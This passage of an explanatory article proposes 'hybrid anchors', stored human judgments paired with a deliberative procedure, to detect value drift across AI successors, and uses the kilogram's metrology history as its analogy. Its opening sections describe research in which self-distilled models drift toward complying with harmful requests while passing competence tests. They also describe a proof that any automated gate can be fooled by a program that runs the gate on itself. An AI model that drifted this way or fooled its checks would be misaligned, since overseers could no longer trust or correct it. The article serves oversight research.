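# Hybrid anchors: pairing stored human judgments with a procedure to keep AI successors true to their values

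## What a hybrid anchor is and why neither half is enough

A hybrid anchor is a method for checking whether AI systems still hold the values that people meant them to hold. It combines a procedure for working out what is valuable or right, such as a deliberation among many people, with something kept from an earlier time, such as a collection of recorded human judgments. Nobody fixes the procedure's answers in advance, but people can compare them with what was kept. The idea belongs to AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, and it addresses a problem that arises once AI systems help build their successors.

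That help is already large. By May 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's Claude models were writing more than 80% of the code that it added to its own codebase, though people still chose the goals. Full self-improvement, in which a system designs and trains its successor unaided, had not arrived. If it does, the company warns, the rare misalignment in current models "could compound as the models build their successors". (A successor is an AI system that replaces an earlier one, and the earlier one may have designed it.)

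### How small changes add up

Small changes in values can compound even when every new system passes inspection. Suppose a developer could place a system's values on a line, and each new system passes if it lies within 1 unit of the system it replaces. If 20 successors in a row each move 1 unit in the same direction, all 20 pass, and the last lies 20 units from the original system. An inspector who compared each new system with the original, using the same tolerance, would have rejected the second successor.

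Changes in random directions partly cancel. If each of the 20 steps is as likely to go back as forward, the typical distance from the start is √20, or about 4.5 units, which is still well outside the tolerance. The worst case occurs only if something pushes every step the same way.

Training can supply such a push. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) repeatedly trained language models on their own answers. They began with 20 harmful requests, all of which the models refused or answered safely. In one version of the experiment, a model answered each request with the word "Excellent" added to its prompt, then learned to give the same answer without that word. The updated model produced the answers for the next round. On a separate set of 440 unsafe questions, the compliance rate rose from 31% to 97% for Qwen3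 14B and from 26% to 94% for Phi-4 14B, both open-weight models. Performance in mathematics and in following instructions held up, so a developer who tested each version only for competence would have missed the change.

The researchers' initial hypothesis is that the added word slightly shifts the first few words of an answer and that repetition amplifies the shift. When they added "Do not help with my request" instead, compliance fell or stayed about level. They studied two model families, up to 32 billion parameters, and no inspector checked the models between rounds. The experiment therefore shows that the effect accumulates, but not how many of the individual steps a check against the predecessor would have caught.

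A check can also work exactly as designed and still approve a steady decline. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proved this with a chain of programs and a timed benchmark of 20 tasks. The first program solves every task, but too slowly for the timer, so it scores 0. Its successor solves one task fast, 18 slowly and one not at all, so the timed score rises to 1 while the number of tasks solved falls to 19. Each later program speeds up one more task and loses the ability to solve another. After ten rounds, the timed score has risen to 10 and the number of tasks solved has fallen to 10.

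If the inspector used the same timer, comparing the tenth successor with the original program would show a gain of 10 and miss the loss. Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer time limit, which exposes the loss immediately. An inspector therefore needs both a fixed starting point and a test that covers what changed.

*When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026) provides a little evidence on how current models fare when they revise themselves. Language models rewrote their own standing instructions, and the parent version then judged whether its own answers or the successor's were better, without knowing which were which. For the two models that reliably stopped revising, most of the successors' wins came from the first revision. Of their six later revisions, two were judged better, two worse and two indistinguishable. That is a tiny sample, but it fits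 the worry, because the revisions continued after the improvement had stopped.

### What each half does, and how it fails

The obvious remedy is to keep a stored artefact from the start of the chain, meaning a fixed item that serves as a reference for values. It can be a set of test cases with answers, recorded human judgments, or a preserved model or mind. Its keepers may hide some of the cases from the system under test and from the people who train it, because a system that has seen the answers can reproduce them without sharing the judgment behind them. These hidden cases are called held-out cases. The 440 unsafe questions in the self-distillation experiment were held-out cases, since none of them was among the 20 training requests.

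A stored set has no answers to questions that its makers did not foresee. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), a study of how institutions might preserve values over very long periods, gives the Bible as an example. Its writers did not record enough of their views for anyone to determine what they would have thought about dilemmas that new technologies create, so someone else has to extend the old answers to the new cases. A stored set also keeps its makers' errors. If they took for granted that wives must obey their husbands, preserving the set faithfully would ensure that every later system with a fairer view failed the test.

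A procedure is a rule for working out what is valued or right, with answers that nobody fixes in advance. It may be a deliberation, a vote or an extrapolation, meaning an estimate of what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. Its appeal is that it can take up new questions and correct old mistakes. But the people or systems in charge can run it wrongly, say by losing half of the submissions. A faction can capture it by choosing who takes part. The meaning of its terms can also shift, so that an "informed" participant comes to mean one who already accepts a certain conclusion. In each case the procedure still produces an answer in the usual form, and outsiders notice nothing wrong because nobody knew beforehand what the answer should be.

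Automated judges have a similar problem. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) uses the term "evaluator drift" for changes in the criteria by which a system judges updates. If developers revise a judge using outputs it selected earlier, each round may reinforce its blind spots.

Moser and colleagues also show that no fully automated gate can judge every program correctly. For any such gate, they construct a candidate program that runs the gate on itself, then behaves badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it, so either verdict is wrong. The theorem concerns worst cases, and it does not cover a gate that consults a living human. Adding a file of old human judgments does not avoid the problem, because the program can contain the same file. The theorem therefore applies to any hybrid anchor operated by machines alone, however many judgments it stores.

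A hybrid anchor pairs a procedure with a stored artefact that serves as a check on the procedure's output. Suppose a developer stores 500 cases with the answers of a human panel. Four years later, a deliberation produces a new set of principles. The developer applies them to the old cases and gets the panel's answer on 480 and a different answer on 20. Those 20 differences may reveal value drift, a change in values that the original values, properly applied to new information, would not endorse. They may also reveal moral learning, a change in moral judgment that corrects an earlier error or applies the earlier values better. Telling the two apart takes criteria beyond the mismatch itself. If the keepers conclude that the panel was wrong, they can make an amendment, which is a change to a stored artefact under rules fixed beforehand. Without such rules, anyone who disliked a failed check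 could edit the stored answers until it passed.

### Why "checksum" is only partly the right word

The closest familiar device is the checksum, a short number that a computer calculates from the contents of a file. Someone who keeps the number can recalculate it years later and compare the two. If nobody meant to alter the file, a mismatch means corruption, and the fix is to replace the file with a clean copy.

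This fits one part of a hybrid anchor well, namely the safekeeping of the stored artefact. Its keepers can confirm that every character of the recorded judgments is unchanged, and Forethought argues that digital error correction could keep such data intact for millions of years. It also points out that error correction protects the data and the execution of the program, but does not prevent changes that come from processing the data correctly, as when a system learns more about the world, its concepts shift, and the same stored sentence leads to different conduct.

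Comparing the artefact with the procedure differs from checking a file against its checksum. A mismatch may mean that the stored answer was wrong, in which case restoring the "clean copy" would bring the error back. A match is also weaker evidence, because a checksum depends on the entire file, whereas 500 cases are a sample from an unlimited range of situations. A successor could agree on every one of them and go wrong on the next. Keepers also want to know how big a disagreement is and whether ordinary variation could explain it, which a checksum doesn't measure.

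### How laboratories handle disagreement

Metrology, the science of measurement, has worked on that problem for a long time. An inspector checks a shop's scale with test weights, a laboratory has checked those weights against more accurate ones, and so on up to a national standard. Each check is a calibration. A measurement is traceable if an unbroken, documented chain of calibrations, each with a stated uncertainty, links it to a reference. The official definition is under *metrological traceability* in the international vocabulary of the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM).

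Every link adds some uncertainty, and the definition requires laboratories to account for it. If 20 links each contribute an independent uncertainty of 1 unit, the final result has an uncertainty of about 4.5 units (√20), as in the random chain of successors. The laboratory has to state this total, but nobody tracks it in a chain of AI systems where each passes a check against its predecessor.

JCGM notes that the description of a reference must include when it was used to set up the chain, and that traceability does not guarantee that there are no mistakes. Both points apply directly to stored judgments. A perfect record tracing a judgment back to a panel in 2026 would show where the judgment came from, but not whether the panel was right.

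Laboratories therefore also compare results with each other. In a key comparison, several laboratories measure the same thing and compare their results with an agreed reference value. BIPM's *Measurement comparisons in the CIPM MRA* (2021), the rulebook of the International Bureau of Weights and Measures, requires the protocol to describe in advance how the organisers will calculate that value, so that no one can later choose a formula that favours a particular laboratory. Participants may use different techniques, but each must report its uncertainty along with its result, and they generally may not withdraw.

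The reference value is usually a weighted mean, in which more certain results count for more. BIPM's *Guide to the Consensus Value of the kilogram* (2025) describes such an average for mass. Each result is commonly weighted by one divided by the square of its uncertainty. If one laboratory reports 100 with an uncertainty of 1 and another reports 103 with an uncertainty of 2, the weights are 1 and ¼, and the weighted mean is 100.6, compared with a simple mean of 101.5.

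To decide whether two results really disagree, laboratories use the expanded uncertainty, U. They take the standard uncertainty, which works like a standard deviation, and multiply it by a factor, typically 2, so that the range from U below the result to U above it has about a 95% chance of containing the true value. The normalised error then divides the difference between two results by their combined expanded uncertainty:

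E = |x₁ − x₂| / √(U₁² + U₂²)

Eurachem's *Understanding PT performance assessment*, a leaflet for laboratories that take part in proficiency tests, treats a value below 1 as acceptable. A value above 1 means the results disagree by more than their stated uncertainties explain.

Say two laboratories weigh the same parcel. The first reports 100.0 grams with U = 0.3, and the second reports 100.6 grams with U = 0.4. The combined uncertainty is √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5, so E = 0.6 / 0.5 = 1.2, which means at least one laboratory has a problem but doesn't show which. If the second laboratory had claimed U = 0.8, E would have dropped to about 0.7 and the same gap would have passed, so a laboratory can pass by overstating its uncertainty. One guard against this in the BIPM rules is a list of the main sources of uncertainty that every participant must evaluate.

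The formula also assumes that the two results are independent. Laboratories that calibrated their scales with the same faulty weight will agree closely even though their measurements are wrong. A hybrid anchor would have the same problem if an AI model helped write the stored answers and later ran the deliberation.

### What a moral judgment lacks

AI testing falls short of these standards even when it has nothing to do with morality, and moral judgments add further difficulties. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes AI testing as a field with little metrology, where researchers often cannot compare results from one test to the next.

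Differences between moral judgments, unlike differences in mass, have no unit of measurement. If a stored answer forbids doctors to mislead a patient, and a successor's answer lets them hold back bad news for a day, no one can measure how far apart the two answers are. A developer can instead count the cases where the answers differ, such as 20 out of 500, or 4%, but this gives a reversal on torture the same weight as a reversal on table manners. Weighting the cases by importance would help, but choosing the weights is itself a contested moral judgment.

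There is also no agreed uncertainty to put into the formula. The spread of votes on a panel can't serve as one, because it measures only how much the members differ, and a unanimous panel can share a mistake. Automated monitoring has a similar problem. *SAHOO* (2026), a framework for self-improving systems, sets its drift thresholds from measurements in a calibration phase. This is better than choosing them arbitrarily, but the measurements show how much a system ordinarily varies, not how much it should be allowed to vary. Anyone free to choose U₁ and U₂ can make E as small as they like.

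Two moral judgments may also only seem to concern the same thing. Laboratories in a key comparison can pass around the same metal weight, but it is unclear whether an old verdict about opening other people's letters applies to software that summarises a user's mail. The two halves may even measure different things. One may record what a panel valued in 2026 while the other estimates what people would value after long reflection, so they could differ without either being mistaken. Philosophers also dispute whether moral judgments describe facts at all, and if they do not, there is no true value for the two results to be near.

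Nobody can yet compute normalised error for values, so it serves here as a model of how to reason about disagreement. A developer can still follow the metrologists' practices by dating the stored judgments, settling the rule for comparison before seeing any results, and publishing the mismatches.

Nobody has run a complete hybrid anchor across many generations of AI. The full schemes are still proposals, such as a human veto on what a superintelligence works out, or preserved minds that judge later decisions. But the parts of these schemes have longer histories. Metrologists relied on one metal cylinder for 130 years, the organisers of an American reading test had to work out whether the pupils or the test had changed, and courts have rules for overruling their own decisions. AI developers now test models against written principles. All of these cases raise the question of which half gives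 way when the two disagree, and who decides.

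## The kilogram as a metal cylinder, 1889 to 2019

From 1889 to 2019, the kilogram was defined as the mass of one metal cylinder, the international prototype of the kilogram, kept in a safe at Sèvres, outside Paris. Its keepers could not tell whether it had changed over a century, and the weights they used in its place drifted for years before they found out. They had these problems even though the cylinder should be an easy case for a stored reference, since only one of its properties matters and a modern balance can compare it with a copy to within about 1 microgram (µg), a billionth of a kilogram.

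### One cylinder and its copies

The treaty that created BIPM in 1875 also put it in charge of a new kilogram. For continuity, the new kilogram had to match the old French one, a platinum cylinder from the end of the 18th century that supposedly had the mass of a litre of water. Davis (2003), in *The SI unit of mass*, describes how metallurgists made three new cylinders from a harder alloy, 90% platinum and 10% iridium. One of them matched the old kilogram exactly when metrologists compared the two in 1880, and it became the prototype.

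Measurements in 1939 indicated that the old cylinder had lost about 430 µg since the two were matched. This did not change the kilogram, because the new cylinder defined it by then. If the old cylinder had still defined the kilogram, the same measurements would have meant that the new cylinder had become heavier.

BIPM had 40 more cylinders made, each within 1,000 µg of the international prototype, and about 30 of them went to member countries by lot in 1889. Each national prototype came with a certificate stating how far its mass differed from the international prototype's, so it did not have to weigh exactly 1 kg. The American cylinder, K20, was 39 µg light.

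The prototype stayed in the safe with its official copies, which eventually numbered six. Opening the vault took three keys, held by BIPM's director, the French national archives and the president of the International Committee for Weights and Measures (CIPM), which supervises BIPM. For everyday calibrations BIPM used working standards, which were other cylinders whose masses it had measured against the prototype. A steel weight in an American laboratory was thus traceable to the prototype through K20 and a working standard.

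### A gap of 50 micrograms

BIPM recalled the national prototypes for checking three times. In the first round, from 1899 to 1911, it left the international prototype in the safe and used the average of a group of cylinders that agreed with each other as the reference. Apart from one badly damaged cylinder, only two had changed by as much as 50 µg. In a history of BIPM published in 1927, Charles Guillaume extrapolated from such results that the definition would be stable to within 10 µg for 10,000 years.

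In 1939, a comparison with the official copies suggested that the prototype might have lost some tens of micrograms. War interrupted the work. When BIPM resumed it in 1946, the staff cleaned all the cylinders without measuring how much mass this removed, which made the results hard to interpret. The third round, from 1988 to 1992, used far better balances and gave clearer results. Most of the official copies had gained about 50 µg relative to the prototype over a century, and so had many of the national prototypes. Of the 27 other cylinders compared, 22 were heavier than at their first calibration.

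A balance only compares masses, so this did not show that the prototype had lost mass. If P is the mass of the prototype and C the mass of a copy, weighing them gives C − P, and that difference had grown by 50 µg. The prototype may have lost 50 µg while the copy stayed the same, the copy may have gained 50 µg, or both may have gained, the copy by 50 µg more. Adding the same amount to every mass leaves every difference unchanged, so seven cylinders give only six independent differences. More weighing makes those six more precise but cannot determine the seven individual masses.

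The fact that dozens of copies gained mass relative to the prototype is only weak evidence that the prototype lost mass. One cylinder losing mass seems more likely than dozens gaining it if the cylinders change independently, but these shared an alloy and much of their treatment. The metrologist who reported the 1946 comparisons wondered whether the prototype's extra glass cover and early storage under partial vacuum had made it age differently. Davis knew of no plausible mechanism for a steady gain in the copies or a loss in the prototype, and he could not rule out that all the cylinders were drifting together.

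Even a convincing answer would have had no official effect. The definition gave the prototype a mass of exactly 1 kg, with no uncertainty, so if someone had scraped 50 µg off it, every other kilogram in the world would by definition have become 50 µg heavier. The keepers could only change how they interpreted the definition. Around the time of the third round, a century after the prototype was made, CIPM decided that the definition meant the mass of the prototype just after BIPM's own cleaning procedure, a rub with a solvent-soaked chamois followed by a steam wash. Dirt on the prototype then no longer counted as part of the kilogram.

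### The campaign of 2014

After the third round, BIPM locked the prototype away for 22 years. BIPM took it out again because metrologists were preparing to define the kilogram by a constant of nature, and their experiments first had to agree with the old unit.

In the meantime the unit had depended on a set of ten working standards. According to BIPM's *Report of the 15th meeting* (2015), the minutes of its mass committee, the staff compared the standards with each other, which gave them only the differences in mass. To work out the masses themselves, they assumed that certain standards had been stable since the last comparison, and chose the assumption that made the whole set look most stable.

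This method fails if all the standards lose mass. Suppose three of them lose 30, 40 and 50 µg. Comparisons show only that the second has lost 10 µg and the third 20 µg relative to the first. If the staff assume the first is stable and correct the records of the other two, all three records agree but are 30 µg too high.

For the campaign, BIPM weighed the prototype, the six official copies and the working standards in groups of six, comparing every pair within a group. Two working standards were in every group so that the results could be linked. The staff washed the prototype and its copies at least twice and measured the change each time. They then calculated the set of masses that best fitted 840 measured differences. Differences alone cannot fix a mass, so the calculation also used the definition of the kilogram, which set the mass of the washed prototype at exactly 1 kg.

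The old gap between the prototype and its copies had stopped growing. *Calibration campaign in anticipation of the kg redefinition* (Stock, 2015) reported that washing had removed an average of 15 µg from the seven cylinders, and that the copies had moved by an average of only 1 µg relative to the prototype since the third round. At 50 µg a century, they would have moved by 11 µg. A cylinder that the French Academy of Sciences had kept unused in Paris also came within 1 µg of its earlier value, which suggests that the shared safe did not explain the agreement.

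The working standards had changed much more. Each had lost between 18 and 88 µg, and the mass unit that BIPM maintained with them was off by 35 µg. Because the standards were lighter than their recorded masses, BIPM overestimated the mass of anything it weighed against them. Stock noted that the staff had seen the standards drift apart but had missed their shared drift because the prototype was not available.

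BIPM had estimated the uncertainty of its unit at 7 µg, but the actual error was 35 µg. The new calibration had an uncertainty of 3 µg. Doubling both uncertainties to get expanded uncertainties gives a normalised error of 35 / √(14² + 6²), or about 2.3. At the committee's meeting, Carl Williams of NIST, the American standards laboratory, called this mismatch the biggest issue. He also asked the committee to recognise the work of Lars Nielsen, a Danish metrologist who had earlier identified a possible problem with the scale. Davis regretted that this work was only then being published.

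Another sign had come from the United States. *The Dissemination of Mass in the United States* (Kubarych and Abbott, 2014) reports that when BIPM recalibrated K20 in 2010, it appeared 45 µg heavier than in 1999. Its check standard, K4, appeared 53 µg heavier a year later. NIST had not noticed because it checked K20 against K4 and other cylinders, and those comparisons had stayed within 4 µg. Much of the shift was probably a change in the standards that BIPM had weighed the American cylinders against, though Kubarych and Abbott treated it as a change in the cylinders themselves.

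### Wear, and what to do about old certificates

The working standards that BIPM had used most had lost the most mass, which suggested wear. Estefanía de Mirandés of BIPM fitted several models to 546 comparisons made between 1992 and 2013. BIPM chose a model in which each standard lost mass with every set of weighings, by an amount that depended on the balance. The model fit best if one balance began wearing the standards in 2004, and BIPM had modified that balance in July 2004.

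The correlation and the date make a good case, but the committee disagreed about how certain the corrections were. BIPM gave them an uncertainty of 3 µg, assuming its chosen model was right. Including the differences between the models would have raised this to 17 µg. Walter Bich, of the Italian standards laboratory, defended leaving these differences out because the models were too similar for their spread to mean much.

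Later data supported the link between handling and mass loss, but how a standard is handled evidently matters as well as how often. De Mirandés (2016), in *Analysis of BIPM mass data focusing on the period 2010-2016*, found that often-used standards were still losing mass, now mostly on a different balance, while a third balance caused little loss despite heavy use. Standard no. 9, weighed about 300 times since the third round, was stable, while no. 63, weighed about 1,900 times, was not.

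The model also allowed BIPM to correct past calibrations. NIST had told its customers that it could not revise old calibrations because it did not know when K20's apparent change had occurred. BIPM had a record of each standard's use and could estimate the error year by year. PTB's *Information on the correction of measurement values of national prototypes*, a notice from the German standards laboratory, puts the corrections at about −4 µg for calibrations in 2003, changing roughly linearly to −35 µg for 2013. By these corrections, about 26 µg of K20's apparent gain of 45 µg came from errors in BIPM's standards.

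CIPM (2015) told national laboratories that BIPM would update its 2003 to 2013 certificates for 1 kg standards. The laboratories were to base future calibrations on the new values and, where appropriate, inform customers and correct their own certificates. Published key comparisons would stay unchanged, with advice on how to link later results to them. PTB offered free corrected certificates for its most accurate calibrations if they were no more than five years old, and otherwise recommended recalibration. Most users were unaffected because the error was detectable only in the most accurate work. The uncertainties that national laboratories claimed at 1 kg ranged from 28 µg to 1,850 µg.

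### Three tiers of standards

In 2015 BIPM reorganised its working standards so that it would notice wear sooner. There are now 12 in three tiers, as Stock and Davidson (2020), in *Report on the Calculation of the CCM Consensus Value for the Kilogram*, explain:

| Tier | Standards | Use | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current use | 6 | Calibrations for national laboratories through the year | Once a year, against the limited-use tier |
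| Limited use | 3 | Once a year | Every five years, against the exceptional-use tier |
| Exceptional use | 3 | Once every five years | Washed before use to restore their 2014 mass |

If handling wears the current-use standards, the yearly comparison shows that they have become lighter relative to the limited-use ones. The limited-use standards wear much more slowly, and the five-year check detects that wear. BIPM also reduced the total number of weighings and, according to Stock (2021), *Overview of mass calibration work and maintenance of BIPM working standards*, grouped its calibrations into two batches a year. National laboratories can therefore no longer get a calibration at any time.

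Comparing the tiers reveals changes that depend on use. Dirt from the air settles on a standard whether or not anyone uses it, so all the unwashed standards gain mass together and the yearly comparison doesn't reveal the gain. BIPM knew this and raised its stated uncertainty each year. In 2019, its staff washed the exceptional-use standards, compared them with the others, and found that about 9 µg of dirt had built up on the lower tiers. BIPM then began to correct for this buildup every year.

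The next five-year check, in 2024, went better. Stock (2025), in *Work program of the BIPM mass laboratories*, reports that the recorded masses of the limited-use standards were only 3 µg too high, within the uncertainty of 5 µg, and concludes that the scheme works reliably. That conclusion is fair, although the check assumes that washing returns the top tier to its mass in 2014, when BIPM last used the prototype.

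### What carries over to stored judgments

The working standards changed because people used them. A stored set of judgments can change in a similar way if its keepers revise it as they apply it. Suppose a case says that a carer may not deceive a patient, and a successor stays silent about a diagnosis. The keepers decide that silence is not deception and add a note saying so. The next successor tells a half-truth, and they stretch the note to cover it. These small changes add up, as they do in a chain of successors, and the set may end up permitting what it was meant to forbid. Keepers could guard against this by leaving one copy without notes and returning to it at long intervals, and by dating every ruling so they can trace errors, as BIPM did with its certificates.

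The prototype's mass was exactly one kilogram by definition, so no measurement could show that it was wrong. Similarly, if a developer defines good values as agreement with a panel's answers from 2026, no disagreement can count as evidence against the panel. More copies of the answers would not help, just as comparing K20 with K4 did not help NIST. Detecting an error requires a comparison with something other than the standard and its copies. Since 2019, the kilogram has been defined by a constant of nature, so the old cylinder's mass can now differ from one kilogram. The official note, CCM's *Calculation of the Consensus Value for the Kilogram 2026* (2026), puts it at 1 kg minus 12 µg, with an uncertainty of 20 µg. A hybrid anchor has no such constant, so its procedure has to provide the independent check on the stored answers.

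Unlike a metal cylinder, a file of test cases doesn't wear with use. A computer can read it a million times without altering a character, and every copy is as good as the original. But the test cases can leak into training, and then they no longer work as held-out cases. Inspecting the file won't reveal the leak, because the file itself hasn't changed.

A developer could still borrow the idea of tiers. Suppose it randomly divides 1,000 held-out cases into two sets of 500, then uses one set on every new version and the other only once every five successors. If a successor agrees with the stored answers on 96% of the familiar set and 81% of the rarely used one, chance is a very unlikely explanation, and the familiar cases have probably leaked. If both sets have leaked equally, the scores will match and the developer won't detect the problem, just as BIPM could not detect dirt that had built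 up equally on all its cylinders. BIPM could wash its cylinders, but a developer has to replace leaked cases, and the people who write the new answers may no longer share the original panel's values.

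## The kilogram since 2019: a definition, ten laboratories and the old standards as a baseline

On 20 May 2019, a constant of nature replaced the metal cylinder at Sèvres as the definition of the kilogram. But BIPM kept its old working standards in use because the experiments that turn the constant into an actual kilogram disagreed. Since 2021, the kilogram that laboratories pass on to their customers has been an average of those experiments, and BIPM uses the old standards to track how the average moves. In this working system, which covers only mass, people regularly compare a procedure's output with a stored artefact.

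### A constant and two ways to use it

The Planck constant, h, relates the energy of a particle of light to its frequency. The unit of h is the joule-second, or kg·m²/s. The metre and the second already had their own definitions, so giving h an exact value (6.62607015 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds) left only one possible size for the kilogram. Laboratories used a known mass to measure h before 2019 and now use the fixed value of h to measure masses, often with the same equipment.

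Most of them use a Kibble balance, which weighs an object against an electromagnetic force. A coil of wire hangs in a magnetic field, and the operators adjust the current through it until the upward force balances the object's weight. The weight is the mass m times the local gravity g. The force is the current I times a factor BL, which depends on the strength of the magnet and the length of the wire:

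mg = BL × I

BL is hard to measure accurately, so the operators eliminate it. They move the coil through the same field at a speed v and measure the voltage V that this generates, which equals BL × v. Combining the two equations gives

m = VI / (gv)

The electrical measurements depend on the Planck constant, h. Quantum standards supply voltages proportional to h/2e and resistances proportional to h/e², where e is the charge of an electron. Since current is voltage divided by resistance, e cancels out of the product of voltage and current, leaving one factor of h. *Measurement of the Planck constant* (2017) reports that NIST reached an uncertainty of 13 parts per billion, or 13 µg in a kilogram, with more than 10,000 weighings on its Kibble balance.

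The other method counts the atoms in a nearly perfect sphere of silicon, about 9 cm across, cut from a single crystal that consists almost entirely of one isotope. The atoms in the crystal are arranged in identical cubes, with eight atoms to a cube. If the sphere has volume V and each cube has edge length a, the sphere contains 8V/a³ atoms, or about 2 × 10²⁵. A laboratory multiplies this number by the mass of one silicon atom, which follows from h, then corrects for flaws in the crystal and adds the mass of the thin layer of oxide and dirt on the surface.

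The two methods have little in common, so a mistake in one is unlikely to turn up in the other.

### Going ahead with results that disagreed

Metrologists had agreed in advance on what had to happen before the change. The Consultative Committee for Mass and Related Quantities (CCM), which advises CIPM, set four conditions. CCM (2013) wanted:

- at least three independent experiments, covering both methods, with consistent values of h and uncertainties of at most 50 parts per billion
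- an uncertainty of at most 20 parts per billion in at least one of them
- a comparison, as direct as possible, between the prototype and the masses used in the experiments
- tested procedures for putting the new definition into practice.

BIPM's 2014 campaign dealt with the comparison, but consistency proved harder. *Model uncertainty and reference value of the Planck constant* (2016) analysed the available results with two statistical models, and the data looked inconsistent under both. One model allowed for sources of error that the laboratories had missed, and the other allowed for results centred on different values.

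By 2017, after new measurements, there were eight results, and Stock and Davidson report that some still differed by as much as four standard uncertainties. NIST's value was 33 parts per billion below the one that became official, a gap of 2.5 times NIST's stated uncertainty.

CCM went ahead anyway, saying it expected the agreed value of h to be good enough for even the most demanding uses. CCM (2017) listed the four conditions as met, but the word "consistent" was missing from the one about three experiments. In the same document, CCM acknowledged that the most recent results failed the standard test of consistency. CCM did not argue that the original condition required only three consistent experiments and that three of the eight may have agreed. That argument would have been weak, since choosing three results that agree doesn't explain the others.

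It departed from a rule set in advance, though outsiders could see this because both texts were public. According to *Dissemination of the kilogram following its redefinition* (Stock, Davidson and Fang, 2022), kilograms from different countries could have differed by up to 70 µg if each laboratory had relied on its own experiment. To prevent this, CCM asked the laboratories to use a common average until their results agreed.

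The redefinition did not change anyone's mass values. Metrologists had calculated the official value of the Planck constant, h, from experiments that used the old kilogram, so the new unit started out the same size as the old one. The change shifted the uncertainty from h to the prototype. h, which had an uncertainty of 10 parts per billion, became exact, and the prototype, which had been exactly 1 kg, was still 1 kg but with an uncertainty of 10 µg.

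A developer who wanted to move from stored judgments to a deliberation could arrange a similar handover by adjusting the deliberation until it reproduced the stored answers. This would avoid a sudden change in a successor's conduct, but it would also carry over the old panel's mistakes. Metrologists did not have this problem, because the size of the kilogram is a convention and cannot be wrong.

### How ten laboratories make one kilogram

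The common average is called the consensus value. CCM (2019) fixed most of the rules for it a few days before the new definition took effect. Each round works as follows:

1. Every participating laboratory uses its experiment to determine the mass of one or two 1 kg weights, then sends them to BIPM. It has to run the experiment again for each round.
2. BIPM compares the weights with each other and with its working standards, whose recorded masses go back to the prototype.
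3. For each laboratory, BIPM takes the mass that the laboratory reported and subtracts the mass on the old scale. The weighted mean of these differences is the reference value.
4. A CCM task group takes the simple average of the last three reference values, reviews the change and sets the new consensus value.
5. National laboratories adjust their own mass scales to match.

Ten laboratories, including BIPM's own, took part in the 2024 round. *Key comparison of kilogram realizations* (Stock, Conceição and colleagues, 2026) reports that BIPM measured 468 mass differences among the laboratories' weights and its reference standards. The laboratories checked their weights before and after the trip to BIPM, and 15 of the 18 had changed by no more than 10 µg.

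The Chinese laboratory's two weights gave results 195 µg apart. Nobody found the cause, and BIPM and the laboratory agreed to leave one of the results out. That is easier to justify than dropping a result because other laboratories disagree with it, since the laboratory's own results contradicted each other.

The 2024 reference value was −10.7 µg, meaning that a weight of exactly 1 kg on the old scale measures 10.7 µg lighter, on average, when laboratories start from the Planck constant. The Canadian laboratory, NRC, had the smallest uncertainty, so its result counted for about 30% of the weighted average. Without it, the reference value would have been about −19 µg.

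### Why the old standards are still needed

BIPM needs the old standards to compare results from different years, though not to compare the ten laboratories within a single year. Between rounds, laboratories rebuild their equipment, new laboratories join, and the weights they send may change. If all the experiments shifted by 10 µg between rounds, they would still agree with each other and each would still appear to produce 1 kg, so BIPM could detect the shift only by comparing them with something that had stayed the same.

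In their reports on the comparisons, BIPM's staff note that, for this purpose, the mass unit they maintain with the old standards has to be stable but doesn't have to be accurate. Even the metal can change, as long as BIPM uses its tiers of standards to detect the change and correct for it. Stock and Davidson put the uncertainty in the unit's stability from 2019 to 2025 at 5 µg.

NRC used an old standard in a similar way within its own laboratory. It measured a 500 g cylinder with its Kibble balance in 2024 and again in 2025, and the results differed by 7 µg. Comparisons with K74, Canada's platinum-iridium prototype, indicated that the cylinder had changed by 6.4 µg. Almost all of the difference therefore came from the cylinder rather than the balance. NRC could work this out without relying on K74's absolute mass.

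The baseline's stability is still partly an assumption. *Dissemination of the kilogram from the consensus value of 2020* (Stock, 2021) compared a trial round in 2016 with the first official round in 2019. The masses reported by the four laboratories that took part in both fell by between 14 and 60 µg relative to BIPM's standards. These drops differed too much for a change in the standards alone to explain them. Such a change would push all the results in the same direction, as happened here, but four independent changes would also go the same way one time in eight. BIPM's guide to the consensus value attributes the shift to the experiments.

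Stored judgments could serve as this kind of baseline for a deliberation. Suppose a developer holds a new deliberation every five years and applies its conclusions to the same 500 stored cases. The first deliberation's conclusions match the stored answers on 480 cases, the second's on 465 and the third's on 450. The trend shows that the conclusions are changing, even if nobody still believes that all the stored answers are correct. The developer should also record which cases changed, because two deliberations could each differ from the stored answers on 20 cases and have none of those cases in common.

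### The figures for 2026

The consensus value that took effect on 1 March 2026 came from the rounds of 2019, 2021 and 2024:

(−18.8 − 15.2 − 10.7) / 3 = −14.9 µg

The previous value was −7 µg, so this would have been a change of 7.9 µg. Under CCM's rules, the task group reviews changes and, if necessary, limits them to 5 µg per round. After its review, the group applied the limit and set the value at −12 µg. National laboratories had to lower their mass values by 5 µg, according to BIPM's *Third Consensus Value of the Kilogram to be Implemented*.

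Between 2021 and 2024, the reference value from the measurements rose by 4.5 µg, but the official consensus value fell by 5 µg. The consensus value averages only the last three rounds, so the 2024 result replaced the 2016 trial's result of about +12 µg.

The old kilogram lost its influence in the same way. The 2021 consensus value, −2 µg, was the average of 0 for the prototype itself, +12 µg for the 2016 trial and −19 µg for the 2019 round. For the 2023 value, the result of the 2021 round replaced the prototype's 0, and the average moved to −7 µg. The prototype, which had once defined the unit, thus supplied a third of the first average and none of the second, though its working standards remained as the baseline. CCM had set this schedule in advance, so nobody had to decide during a disagreement how much the old kilogram should still count.

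CCM chose the consensus value's official uncertainty of 20 µg rather than calculating it. The average of the three reference values alone would have an uncertainty of 4.7 µg. CCM picked 20 µg because that was typical of well-established experiments and it wanted newer ones to aim for the same figure. BIPM adds in its guide that 20 µg is large enough to bring the most accurate experiments into agreement.

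CCM's choice has some of the same effect as a laboratory overstating its own uncertainty, except that CCM announced the figure beforehand and applies it to everyone. This disadvantages the more accurate laboratories. For example, NRC's experiment has an uncertainty of about 12 µg, but its customers get a kilogram with an uncertainty of at least 20 µg.

### Canada and Germany

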